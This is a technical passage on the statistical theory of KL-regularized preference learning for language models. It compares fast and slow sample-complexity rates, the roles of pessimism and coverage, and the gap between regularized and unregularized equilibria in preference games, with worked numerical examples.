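The sign of the reward error matters, as a small example shows. Suppose $\eta=5$ and the optimal policy plays a response $c$ 1% of the time. The learner misjudges the reward of $c$ by $0.5$ and knows the reward of the only other response exactly. The bound at $\pi^\star$ is $5\times0.01\times0.25=0.0125$. If the learner undervalues $c$, it loses $0.0014$, well within the bound. If it overvalues $c$, it plays $c$ 11% of the time and loses $0.034$, which exceeds the bound and is 24 times the loss from undervaluing $c$.

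The four results so far differ in two independent choices.

| | Without pessimism | With pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and reward errors bounded separately | $1/\epsilon^2$, all policies covered | $1/\epsilon^2$, optimal policy covered |
| Curvature of the penalty used | $\eta/\epsilon$, all policies covered | $\eta/\epsilon$, optimal policy covered |

For bandits, the rate improves down each column because of curvature, and the coverage condition weakens from left to right because of pessimism.

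### The value of pessimism with reference data

The division is less clear when the KL penalty limits how badly the data can cover a policy. As in games, the plug-in estimator achieves a fast rate with reference data alone, but with an exponential factor. Pessimism replaces that factor with the coverage coefficient of $\pi^\star$, which is at most $e^\eta$ but may be much smaller.

Suppose response $b$ always has reward $0.5$, while $c$ has reward 1 with probability $0.1$ and 0 otherwise. The reference plays $c$ with probability $1/n$ and $b$ the rest of the time. The optimal policy also plays $b$ almost always, so its coverage coefficient is about 1. In about 3.7% of datasets, $c$ appears exactly once and has reward 1, so the plug-in estimator ranks $c$ above $b$. For large $n$, its loss in those datasets is about $8.6/n$ at $\eta=5$, $119/n$ at $\eta=10$ and $18{,}700/n$ at $\eta=20$. A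 pessimistic learner assigns $c$ a lower value than $b$ because $c$ has only one sample.

The plug-in estimator therefore keeps the $1/n$ rate here, but with an exponential factor that is unrelated to how well the data cover $\pi^\star$. The example requires $c$ to become rarer as the dataset grows. With a fixed reference policy, $c$ would eventually appear often enough to correct the mistake, and the advantage of pessimism would fade.

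### Lower bounds and the two regimes in η

No method can beat the rate $\eta/\epsilon$ in general. Zhao, Ye and colleagues prove that for $\eta>4$ and small $\epsilon$, some bandits require at least a constant times

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\eta}{\epsilon},\frac1{\epsilon^2}\Big\}\log N$$

samples, and they prove the same for Bradley–Terry comparisons. This bound doesn't say how the number depends on coverage. The KL-PCB paper adds that dependence. For $\eta>2.8$ and any $C$ between 2 and $e^{\eta/4}$, it constructs a bandit whose density-ratio coefficient for $\pi^\star$ is at most $C$ and which requires $C$ times as many samples.

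Single-policy coverage is necessary in the sense that, by the lower bound, the number of samples any method needs grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient. Coverage therefore still matters under the KL penalty, although the coefficient is at most $e^\eta$ when the reference supplies the data. The upper bound uses $D^2_{\pi^\star}$ while the lower bound uses the density ratio, and neither coefficient is always within a constant factor of the other.

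Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, close this gap for finite problems with $S$ prompts and $A$ responses. They run KL-PCB with a separate bonus for each response, based on how often it appears in the data. The original bonus has to allow for errors across the whole function class, which costs an extra factor of $SA$. With $C$ for the coefficient of $\pi^\star$, their loss bound is

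$$\min\Big\{\frac{\eta\,SAC}{n},\ \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\Big\}$$

up to logarithms, and they prove matching lower bounds in both regimes. The fast rate begins once $n$ exceeds about $\eta^2SAC$. If $SAC=1000$, that is 1,000 samples at $\eta=1$ and 25,000 at $\eta=5$. Munos and colleagues' penalty weight of $0.008$ corresponds to $\eta=125$ for rewards between 0 and 1, and the fast rate then begins at about 16 million samples.

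This result also helps separate the effects of curvature and pessimism, because both regimes use the same pessimistic algorithm and coverage condition. Pessimism gives two bounds on the loss, the average of $|\Delta|$ under $\pi^\star$ and $\eta$ times the average of $\Delta^2$. The second is smaller once typical errors are below $1/\eta$. The rate changes only then, when the penalty's curvature begins to matter.

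The hardest problems to learn differ between the regimes. With a strong penalty, the learner has to estimate many rewards at once. Suppose about half the responses have rewards above or below $1/2$ by $\delta\approx\sqrt{A/n}$, a difference barely detectable in the data. Each mistake adds about $\eta\delta^2/A$ to the suboptimality, so mistakes on a constant fraction of the $A$ responses add about $\eta A/n$ in total.

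With a weak penalty, the hard case has many tied best responses. The KL-regularized optimum divides its probability among them in proportion to the reference, however large $\eta$ is. If the reference is uniform and a third of the responses are best, its coverage coefficient is only 3. A policy that always plays one best response has coefficient $A$. The learner still can't reliably tell the good responses from the bad ones, and loses about $\sqrt{A/n}$. So a regularized policy can have a small coverage coefficient even when a single best response is hard to find.

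### Other penalties as a check

If curvature sets the rate, other curved penalties should have fast rates too, with a different dependence on coverage. Consider penalties of the form $\frac1\eta\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)f(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$ with $f$ convex. Let $w(a)=\pi^\star(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$. For small reward errors $\Delta(a)$, a second-order expansion bounds the loss by about

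$$\frac\eta2\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\frac{\Delta(a)^2}{f''(w(a))}.$$

Errors on rare responses matter more when the penalty $f$ has little curvature at large ratios $w(a)$. In a finite bandit, the squared error for a response is of order $1/(n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$, so the weighted sum of these errors grows like $\sum_a 1/f''(w(a))$.

| Penalty | $f(w)$ | $f''(w)$ | Samples in a finite bandit |
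|---|---|---|---|
| $\chi^2$ | $(w-1)^2/2$ | $1$ | $\eta SA/\epsilon$ |
| KL | $w\log w$ | $1/w$ | $\eta SAC/\epsilon$ |
| Forward KL | $-\log w$ | $1/w^2$ | $\eta SAC^2/\epsilon$ |

For the $\chi^2$ divergence and every other penalty with strongly convex $f$, Zhao and colleagues prove that the plug-in estimator needs about $\eta\log N/(\alpha\epsilon)$ samples, where $\alpha$ is the strong convexity constant. This bound has no coverage coefficient because the loss depends on the squared error under the reference policy, which least squares controls. A lower bound matches it, so pessimism cannot improve the rate. The target also differs from the KL case, since the $\chi^2$ penalty keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference.

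Their simulations agree with this. In linear bandits with three different reference policies, the KL losses stay different as $n$ grows, while the $\chi^2$ losses become nearly equal. On handwritten digits, the KL losses for two reference policies differ at first and then converge. These are small problems, and some come directly from the lower-bound proofs, so they test the theory but don't show how it applies to language models.

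Forward KL penalizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which reverses the arguments of ordinary KL. Its $f$ is convex but not strongly convex, so the $\chi^2$ result doesn't apply. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) still proves the rate in the table, using a pessimistic method. Its lower bound is of order $\eta SA/\epsilon$, so the $1/\epsilon$ dependence is tight, but the factor $C^2$ has not been proven necessary. As with ordinary KL, the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak.

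Forward KL also shows what is special about the usual direction. Its optimal policy is

$$\pi^\star(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\eta\,(\lambda-r(a))},$$

with $\lambda$ above the largest reward and chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Take $\eta=5$ and two responses whose rewards differ by $0.6$. The worse one then has probability below $1/(5\times0.6)=1/3$, so the better one has more than $2/3$, however rare it is under the reference. No limit like $e^\eta$ exists, and reference data alone guarantee nothing about coverage. The fast rate survives because the penalty is curved, but the coverage has to come from an assumption.

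### Greedy sampling and online learning

The same division appears in online learning, with optimism in place of pessimism. An optimistic learner overvalues responses it has little data on, so it tries them and collects more. Ji and colleagues report that, for KL-regularized bandits, earlier optimistic methods have regret (the total loss over $T$ rounds) that grows like $\eta\log T$, times factors for the size and complexity of the function class. For a single prompt with $A$ responses, the bound is the smaller of $\eta A\log^2T$ and $\sqrt{AT}$, up to further logarithmic factors. Without a KL penalty, regret generally grows like $\sqrt T$.

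Wu and colleagues achieve logarithmic regret without optimism, for general preferences as well as Bradley–Terry. In each round of their greedy sampling, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the reference. The learner then updates its policy as in their offline method. Its regret is of order

$$e^\eta\,d\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

where $d$ is the eluder dimension, which measures how often a new comparison can still reveal something that earlier ones left undetermined. Deliberate exploration is unnecessary because the reference can produce every response that any regularized equilibrium uses, at most $e^\eta$ times less often. The exponential is the price of relying on the reference for exploration.

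Wu and colleagues call their offline coverage condition single-policy coverage, but the policy is the reference rather than the optimum, so the condition differs from the one KL-PCB uses. Relying on reference coverage adds an exponential factor to their Bradley–Terry bound. About $\eta e^{2\eta}/\epsilon$ samples are enough if the data cover pairs of reference responses, while KL-PCB's bound has no separate exponential factor.

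In their simulations, with six responses and $\eta=1$, regret grows similarly under greedy sampling and optimism, but is slightly higher under greedy sampling. This is weak evidence against optimism in general. At $\eta=1$ the factor $e^\eta$ is only $2.7$, so the experiment doesn't test the weak penalties under which optimism should help most.

According to Zhao and colleagues, Nayak and colleagues (2025) achieve regret that grows only polylogarithmically in $T$ for online learning in zero-sum Markov games. So the fast rate doesn't require a single player, a single step or a fixed dataset. But an online learner can collect the comparisons it lacks, so this result can't show what an offline dataset has to cover.

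### What carries over to games

If $g(a,b)=R(a)-R(b)$ with $R$ between 0 and 1, the game splits into one bandit for each player, and the regularized duality gap is the sum of the losses in the two bandits. Unilateral coverage then amounts to all-policy coverage of the bandit.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem that games don't need pessimism assumes unilateral coverage, and under the corresponding condition a bandit learner doesn't need pessimism either. Their result belongs in the lower left cell of the earlier table. It shows that pessimism is unnecessary when the data cover all unilateral deviations, but leaves open whether a pessimistic learner could succeed with less coverage.

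The argument carries over to games that split into bandits. The KL-PCB paper extends its method to Bradley–Terry comparisons and again needs only single-policy coverage. In other games, the key step of its proof fails for the opponent. Because the game is zero-sum, lowering Player 1's payoffs raises Player 2's, so an estimate that is pessimistic for Player 1 is optimistic for Player 2. Player 2's path then moves toward the responses with the largest errors, and the covariance that helped Player 1 has the wrong sign for Player 2.

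Coverage of the equilibrium pair still gives a fast rate in a regularized game, but with an exponential factor. Every policy on the relevant paths is within a factor of $e^{4\eta}$ of $\pi^\star$, so $C_{\text{single}}$ can replace $C_{\text{uni}}$ in the earlier bounds with that extra factor. KL-PCB avoids such a factor in bandits, but it is unclear whether a better method could avoid it in games.

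Cui and Du's two games show that it can't. They differ only in the payoff at $(a_2,b_1)$. If we add a KL penalty toward a uniform reference and draw half the data from each game's equilibrium pair, $C_{\text{single}}$ is at most 2 in both games. For large $\eta$, both equilibria play $(a_2,b_1)$ with probability about $e^{-\eta/4}$, so it makes up about that fraction of the data. At $\eta=40$, it appears about once in 22,000 comparisons, and a dataset of 1,000 comparisons has about a 96% chance of not containing it.

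As before, a learner that hasn't seen this pair has an unregularized duality gap of at least $0.25$ in one of the games. With two actions and a uniform reference, the KL divergence from the reference is at most $\log2$, so the penalties can reduce the gap by at most $2\log2/\eta$, which leaves a regularized gap of at least $0.21$ at $\eta=40$. In general, every method needs on the order of $e^{\eta/4}$ comparisons to bring the gap well below $0.25$ in both games, although $C_{\text{single}}$ never exceeds 2.

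Pessimism therefore can't guarantee a bound linear in $\eta$ under single-policy coverage for games, as it does for bandits. In these two games, $C_{\text{uni}}$ is also about $e^{\eta/4}$, so the required number of comparisons grows in proportion to unilateral coverage. This supports the claim that unilateral coverage is necessary, at least for some games with a KL penalty. Letting each response specify a move for both players and averaging the two ways of matching them makes the games antisymmetric. The required number of comparisons is still exponential in $\eta$, with $\eta/8$ in the exponent.

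The construction relies on how the comparisons are paired. Both actions in a comparison come from the same game's equilibrium, much as a dataset might compare two outputs from the same model but never outputs from different models. If the behavior policy chose the two actions independently, $(a_2,b_1)$ would make up about a quarter of the data.

The papers on offline regularized games do not appear to prove a lower bound, but the bandit lower bounds imply one. For one prompt with $A$ responses, the difference between two independent bandit rewards is a noisy observation of $R(a)-R(b)$, so $n$ bandit samples can simulate $n/2$ comparisons. A game learner that needed far fewer comparisons than the bandit bound would also solve the bandit with fewer samples than that bound allows. So when the penalty is strong enough, the regularized duality gap must be at least of order $\eta AC/n$ in some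 games, up to logarithmic factors.

The $1/n$ rate is thus optimal for games too, but the constants may not be. Suppose the coverage coefficient has constant size and payoffs have the form $R(a)-R(b)$. Then both $C_{\text{uni}}$ in its $D^2$ version and $\log|\mathcal G|$ are about $A$, so the upper bound of Zhang and colleagues is about $(\eta+\eta^3)A^2/n$, while the lower bound is about $\eta A/n$. Ji and colleagues removed the extra factor of $A$ in bandits by estimating each response separately. Testing whether the extra factor of $\eta^2$ is necessary would require a game in which the best response depends on the opponent's policy.

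## What the fast rate is worth for the unregularized equilibrium

The $1/n$ rates all bound how far a policy is from the regularized equilibrium. A developer who wants a policy that no other policy beats in comparisons without the KL penalty needs a small unregularized duality gap. With $\eta$ fixed, more data don't bring that gap to zero, because the learner converges to the regularized equilibrium rather than the unregularized one.

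### How far apart the two targets are

Let $\alpha$ be the smallest positive probability that the reference gives to any response (unrelated to the $\alpha$ of potential games). If rivals may use only responses the reference can produce, the log ratio $\log\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$ is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$ for any rival $\pi'$, and so is its average, the KL divergence. The penalty for moving away from the reference is therefore at most $\log(1/\alpha)/\eta$.

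Let $g^\star(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the average payoff of one policy against another, and let $\pi_1'$ be Player 1's most profitable deviation when no penalty counts. Player 1 can make the same deviation in the regularized game, so

$$J(g^\star,\dagger,\pi_2)\;\ge\;g^\star(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\eta}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\eta}.$$

The same argument for Player 2 bounds $J(g^\star,\pi_1,\dagger)$ from above. Subtracting the two inequalities gives

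$$\text{unregularized gap}\;\le\;\text{regularized gap}+\frac{2\log(1/\alpha)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\eta},$$

with the divergences averaged over prompts. Dropping them leaves the simpler bound: the unregularized gap is at most the regularized gap plus $2\log(1/\alpha)/\eta$.

In the running example, $\alpha=0.1$ and people prefer $a$ with payoff $v=0.6$. If both players use the regularized equilibrium policy, either could gain $0.6$ times the policy's probability of playing $b$ by switching to always playing $a$.

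| $\eta$ | Equilibrium probability of $a$ | Unregularized gap at that equilibrium | $2\log(1/\alpha)/\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.168 | 0.998 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 0.691 | 0.371 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.978 | 0.026 | 0.46 |

At $\eta=5$ and $n=1{,}000$, the regularized gap is about $0.004$ by the estimate of $3.8/n$. The unregularized gap is about a hundred times larger. It varies somewhat with the dataset when $n$ is small, then stays at $0.37$ as $n$ grows. A rival that always plays $a$ wins 59% of the time against this policy.

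The inequality looks very loose at $\eta=10$ because the bias falls exponentially in $\eta$ when one response is clearly better. The worst-case bias is still of order $1/\eta$, which shows when the responses are more closely matched. With the same reference and a payoff of $v=2.1/\eta$, the unregularized gap at equilibrium is $2.2/\eta$, about half the bound of $4.6/\eta$. The bias can also be zero, as in the cycle of three people and three responses, where a uniform reference is already an equilibrium policy and remains the equilibrium under the penalty at every $\eta$.

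If a rival can use responses that the reference policy never produces, no value of $\eta$ helps, because the penalty prevents the learner from using those responses.

### Weakening the penalty to reach the other target

Ye and colleagues remark that when $\eta$ is large enough for the penalty to be negligible, their learned policy wins at least $0.5-\epsilon$ of the time against every rival. The conversion inequality shows how large that is. To reach an unregularized gap of $\epsilon$, let the bias take up at most half of it, which requires

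$$\eta=\frac{4\log(1/\alpha)}{\epsilon},$$

and then collect enough data to bring the regularized gap below $\epsilon/2$. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, $\eta$ is about 92. The number of comparisons depends heavily on how the error bound grows with $\eta$. The counts below omit constants and the factor $\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)$.

| Bound on the regularized gap | Growth of $n$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks | $n$ for $\epsilon=0.1$, $\alpha=0.1$ |
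|---|---|---|
| $\eta\,C_{\text{uni}}/n$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1{,}800\,C_{\text{uni}}$ |
| $(\eta+\eta^3)\,C_{\text{uni}}/n$ | $1/\epsilon^4$ | 16 million $\times\,C_{\text{uni}}$ |
| $\eta\,e^{4\eta}/n$ | exponential in $1/\epsilon$ | $10^{163}$ |

The first row corresponds to the linear bound for PELHF. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves an online counterpart for a method called BENPO. Its total regularized gap over $T$ rounds is of order $\eta\log T$, times factors for the size and complexity of the preference function class. The average gap per round is this total divided by $T$, so if $\eta$ grows like $1/\epsilon$, about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds again suffice for an average gap of $\epsilon$.

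So with the best of these bounds, the fast rate for the regularized target becomes the slow rate for the unregularized one. The slow bound of Ye and colleagues depends on $\eta$ only through its coverage coefficient, so it already gave $1/\epsilon^2$ here. The cubic bound of Zhang and colleagues is weaker for this purpose, although it is stronger when $\eta$ is fixed and $n$ is large.

All three rows give sufficient sample sizes, so a large entry doesn't prove that so much data is necessary. The factor $e^{4\eta}$ in the last row comes from letting two density ratios grow to $e^{2\eta}$ each. But no probability exceeds 1, so neither ratio can exceed $1/\alpha$, and the factor is at most $1/\alpha^2$. In the example, this replaces $10^{160}$ with 100, and about 184,000 comparisons from the reference policy are enough. The correction works for short lists of responses, but for a text of 100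 tokens that each have probability one in ten, $1/\alpha^2$ is at least $10^{200}$.

The running example needs far fewer comparisons than any of these counts. In it, $\eta\approx9$ brings the bias below $0.05$. An unpenalized learner that plays whichever response won more often does even better. With 100 comparisons drawn from the reference, it picks the wrong response in fewer than 3% of datasets, so its average unregularized gap is about $0.03$ or less. Clear preferences are easy to learn without regularization, and the slow rate applies when responses are nearly tied.

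Near-ties impose a limit that no choice of $\eta$ can remove. Consider two possible games with responses $a$ and $b$, where the payoff of $a$ against $b$ is $v$ in the first and $-v$ in the second. A policy that plays $a$ with probability $q$ has an unregularized gap of $2v(1-q)$ in the first game and $2vq$ in the second, which add up to $2v$. If $v=1/(2\sqrt n)$, no method can reliably tell the games apart from $n$ comparisons, so every method has an average gap of at least about $1/(4\sqrt n)$ in one of them. This remains true if the learner chooses its own comparisons, because only comparisons of $a$ with $b$ carry information. Reaching an unregularized gap of $\epsilon$ therefore takes at least on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. The upper bounds don't settle whether plug-in learning with a growing $\eta$ ever needs $1/\epsilon^4$.

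### Which published rates are comparable

The regularized $1/n$ rate and the unregularized $1/\sqrt n$ rate bound different errors. Several of the 2026 papers compare the two rates, and some acknowledge this difference more openly than others.

| Result at $1/n$ | Earlier results at $1/\sqrt n$ | Same target? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, two-player games | Ye and colleagues | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, Markov games | Three papers without a penalty, and Ye and colleagues | Only Ye and colleagues, who treat a single step |
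| Chen and Zhang, general-sum games | Two papers without a penalty | No |
| Chen and Zhang, potential games | The "standard" rate, citing papers without a penalty | No |

Chen and colleagues mark which results in their comparison table concern regularized games. In their abstract, they say that the older rates are for unregularized settings, but still describe the new rate as an improvement over them. The corresponding table in Chen and Zhang's paper on general-sum games has columns for the rates, the optimization and the use of pessimism, but none for the regularization penalty, so readers have to find out from the text which results are for regularized games.

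At $\eta=5$, the running example shows why neither kind of result implies the other. The regularized equilibrium has an unregularized gap of $0.37$, and the unregularized equilibrium, which always plays $a$, has a regularized gap of about $0.15$. A learner that converges to one of these policies therefore does not converge to the other, however fast it converges.

The comparison between Zhang et al. and Ye et al. is fair in this respect because both measure error with the same penalty and assume a form of unilateral coverage. The remaining difference is in the proofs, as the sharper analysis of PELHF showed.

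### When the regularized equilibrium is the goal

One can reply that nobody wants the unregularized equilibrium. The reference policy may write fluently and avoid harmful answers, qualities that the comparisons may not measure. Ye and colleagues add that labelers may be unrepresentative, or make mistakes because they lack time, attention or care. They interpret $\eta$ as how much one trusts the preferences. Chen and Zhang call the penalty a functional requirement in language model training because it keeps the policy close to a trusted model.

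The regularized equilibrium does have a sensible meaning in plain comparisons. In the regularized game no rival $\pi'$ gains anything against $\pi^\star$, so $J(g^\star,\pi^\star,\pi')\ge0$. Moving the penalties to the other side gives

$$g^\star(\pi^\star,\pi')\;\ge\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\eta}.$$

If $\pi'$ is no further from the reference than $\pi^\star$ is, the right side is at least zero and $\pi'$ doesn't beat $\pi^\star$ on average. The regularized equilibrium is therefore an ordinary equilibrium among policies whose KL divergence from the reference is no larger than its own. Only a policy further from the reference can beat it, and the margin is at most the extra divergence divided by $\eta$.

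This is much more informative than the worst case over all texts. Suppose a rival draws 64 responses from the reference and submits the one with the highest score. Ye and colleagues cite a bound of $\log N-(N-1)/N$ on the KL divergence of such best-of-$N$ sampling, which is about $3.2$ for $N=64$. At $\eta=62.5$, the rival's payoff against $\pi^\star$ is therefore at most about $0.05$, so it wins at most about 52.5% of the time. A learned policy adds estimation error to this bound. If the rival is as far from the reference as the two Gemma models are from each other, a divergence of 456, the inequality gives no useful limit.

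But the penalty also determines how large a payoff advantage a response needs to make up for a low reference probability. Suppose the reference policy produces one response a tenth as often as another. The equilibrium plays them equally often only if the rare one has a payoff advantage of $\log(10)/\eta$. This is about $0.04$ at $\eta=62.5$ and $0.46$ at $\eta=5$. At $\eta=1$ it is $2.3$, which is larger than any possible payoff difference, so the equilibrium plays the rare response less often even if it always wins. This is desirable if the response is rare because it is unsafe, but not if its rarity is just a flaw in the reference policy.

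The reply therefore supports a particular $\eta$ only if the developer can defend that exchange rate. Ye and colleagues note that developers usually choose $\eta$ by trying several values, and they did so themselves in an offline method, with penalty weights of $0.1$, $0.5$ and $1.0$. The resulting models beat the starting model in 88%, 80% and 71% of comparisons, and Ye and colleagues kept the weakest penalty. This kind of search selects for winning comparisons, which is the unregularized criterion, and can't show whether the reference's unmeasured qualities survived.

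### Moving the reference

A learner can also move the reference instead of weakening the penalty. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) solves a regularized game, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. The solutions converge to an equilibrium of the original game. With a fixed reference, the method reaches only the regularized equilibrium, and a stronger penalty speeds up the computation but moves the result further from the original game's equilibrium. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) also starts each iteration from the latest policy, but makes a single multiplicative update instead of solving a game. The average of its policies approaches an equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ in the number of iterations $T$.

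How much does this gain over a weak penalty? In a preference game, let $\pi_0=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and let $\pi_k$ be the regularized equilibrium with reference $\pi_{k-1}$, so that $\pi_k(a)\propto\pi_{k-1}(a)\,e^{\eta g_{\pi_k}(a)}$. For any rival $u$, taking logarithms and averaging gives

$$\eta\,g(u,\pi_k)=\mathrm{KL}(u\|\pi_{k-1})-\mathrm{KL}(u\|\pi_k)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k-1}),$$

where antisymmetry removes the payoff of $\pi_k$ against itself. Summed over $K$ rounds, the first two terms cancel except at the ends. A rival's average payoff against the $K$ policies is therefore at most $\log(1/\alpha)/(\eta K)$, and the unregularized gap of their average is at most

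$$\frac{2\log(1/\alpha)}{\eta K}.$$

This is the bias bound for a single game with inverse penalty strength $\eta K$. In the running example, each round multiplies the odds of $a$ by $e^{0.6\eta}$, so ten rounds at $\eta=1$ end at exactly the same policy as one game at $\eta=10$. The advantage of iterating is computational, since ten strongly regularized games can be easier to solve than one weakly regularized game.

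With fixed data, the statistical problem remains. The learner fits the payoff once and uses the same $\hat g$ in every round, so the same errors enter the logits again each time. After $K$ rounds,

$$\hat\pi_K(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{k=1}^K\hat g_{\hat\pi_k}(a)\Big),$$

and the density ratio to the original reference can be as large as $e^{2\eta K}$. At $\eta=1$ this limit is about 7 after one round and 485 million after ten. Each round's game has a strong penalty, but that penalty only keeps the policy close to the previous one. To apply the fast-rate guarantee with its modest constants in round $k$, the data would have to cover pairs of responses from $\hat\pi_{k-1}$, a policy that didn't exist when someone collected them.

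If the procedure runs to convergence, it finds an unregularized equilibrium of the fitted game and has the same weakness as the plug-in estimator without a penalty. Because the data in the earlier example with $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ never compare $y_2$ with $y_3$, the procedure can end up always playing $y_2$, which loses every time to $y_3$. This can happen even with unilateral coverage of an unregularized equilibrium, so a learner with fixed data needs either broader coverage or pessimism.

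Collecting new comparisons from each round's policy would keep the data close to the moving reference, but that is online learning, and the near-tie example rules out a general $1/\epsilon$ rate for the unregularized gap there too. Sampling from the current policy may also explore too slowly. Nan and colleagues construct a problem on which the regularized gap of INPO, an iterative method that samples from its latest policy, stays constant until it has roughly $e^{\eta/2}$ samples. Their own methods avoid this exponential dependence on $\eta$ by looking for opponents that expose poorly covered parts of the game.

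### Penalty strengths in practice

The value of a fast rate depends on the $\eta$ that people use. One example is the summarization experiments of Munos and colleagues. More recently, Nan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with penalty weights between $0.0025$ and $0.000625$ on the win-probability scale, which corresponds to $\eta$ between 200 and 800 for payoffs in $[-1,1]$. The last three columns give the sample size at which the linear bound $\eta C/n$ drops below the slow bound $\sqrt{C/n}$, and the factors in the other two bounds.

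| Experiment | Penalty weight | $\eta$ | Linear bound takes over at | $\eta+\eta^3$ | $\eta\,e^{4\eta}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | 0.008 | 62.5 | $3{,}900\,C$ | 244,000 | $10^{110}$ |
| Nan and colleagues, strongest | 0.0025 | 200 | $40{,}000\,C$ | 8 million | $10^{350}$ |
| Nan and colleagues, weakest | 0.000625 | 800 | $640{,}000\,C$ | 512 million | $10^{1393}$ |

Nan and colleagues used 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. If these had been 60,000 offline comparisons, the cubic bound at $\eta=200$ would be about $133\,C$, far above any possible payoff difference. The linear bound would be $0.003\,C$, but it would beat the slow bound only if $C$, including the logarithmic factor, were below $1.5$. At $\eta=800$, the linear bound would need more than ten times as much data to beat the slow bound, even for $C=1$. These training runs are online, so the calculation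 only shows where such penalties fall in the offline theory, which is in or near the slow regime even under the most favorable bound.

The experiments don't show whether weaker penalties are better or worse, because Nan and colleagues increased the step size along with $\eta$. INPO's win rate on a public chat benchmark fell from 53.7% at the default setting to 30.2% at the weakest penalty, below the untrained starting model's 34.8%. Nan and colleagues attribute this decline to the larger steps. With the exploring method DENPO, the win rate rose from 52.0% to 58.3%.

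Published penalty weights can also make $\eta$ look too small when the implementation divides log-probabilities by response length, as Ye and colleagues' does. For two responses of 200 tokens each, their preferred weight of $0.1$ amounts to about $0.0005$ on the whole response, or $\eta\approx1{,}000$. Without that division, it would correspond to $\eta=5$, well within the range where the fast-rate bounds are useful.

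Weak penalties also make the equilibrium harder to compute. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* reviews a method that takes a trial step before each update and converges geometrically. By its guarantee, reducing the KL distance to equilibrium by a factor of $e$ takes about 380 updates at a penalty weight of $0.008$ and 4,800 at $0.000625$. With noisy gradients, an error inversely proportional to the weight remains. The review finds no convergence guarantee at small weights for the policy-gradient version of the method of Munos and colleagues.

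Even at $\eta=800$, the regularization is too strong for the two targets to coincide in the worst case. If the rarest text has probability $\alpha=10^{-100}$, then $2\log(1/\alpha)/\eta$ is still $0.58$. Reducing it to $0.05$ would take $\eta\approx9{,}200$, and the linear bound would then become tighter than the slow one only after about 85 million times $C$ comparisons.
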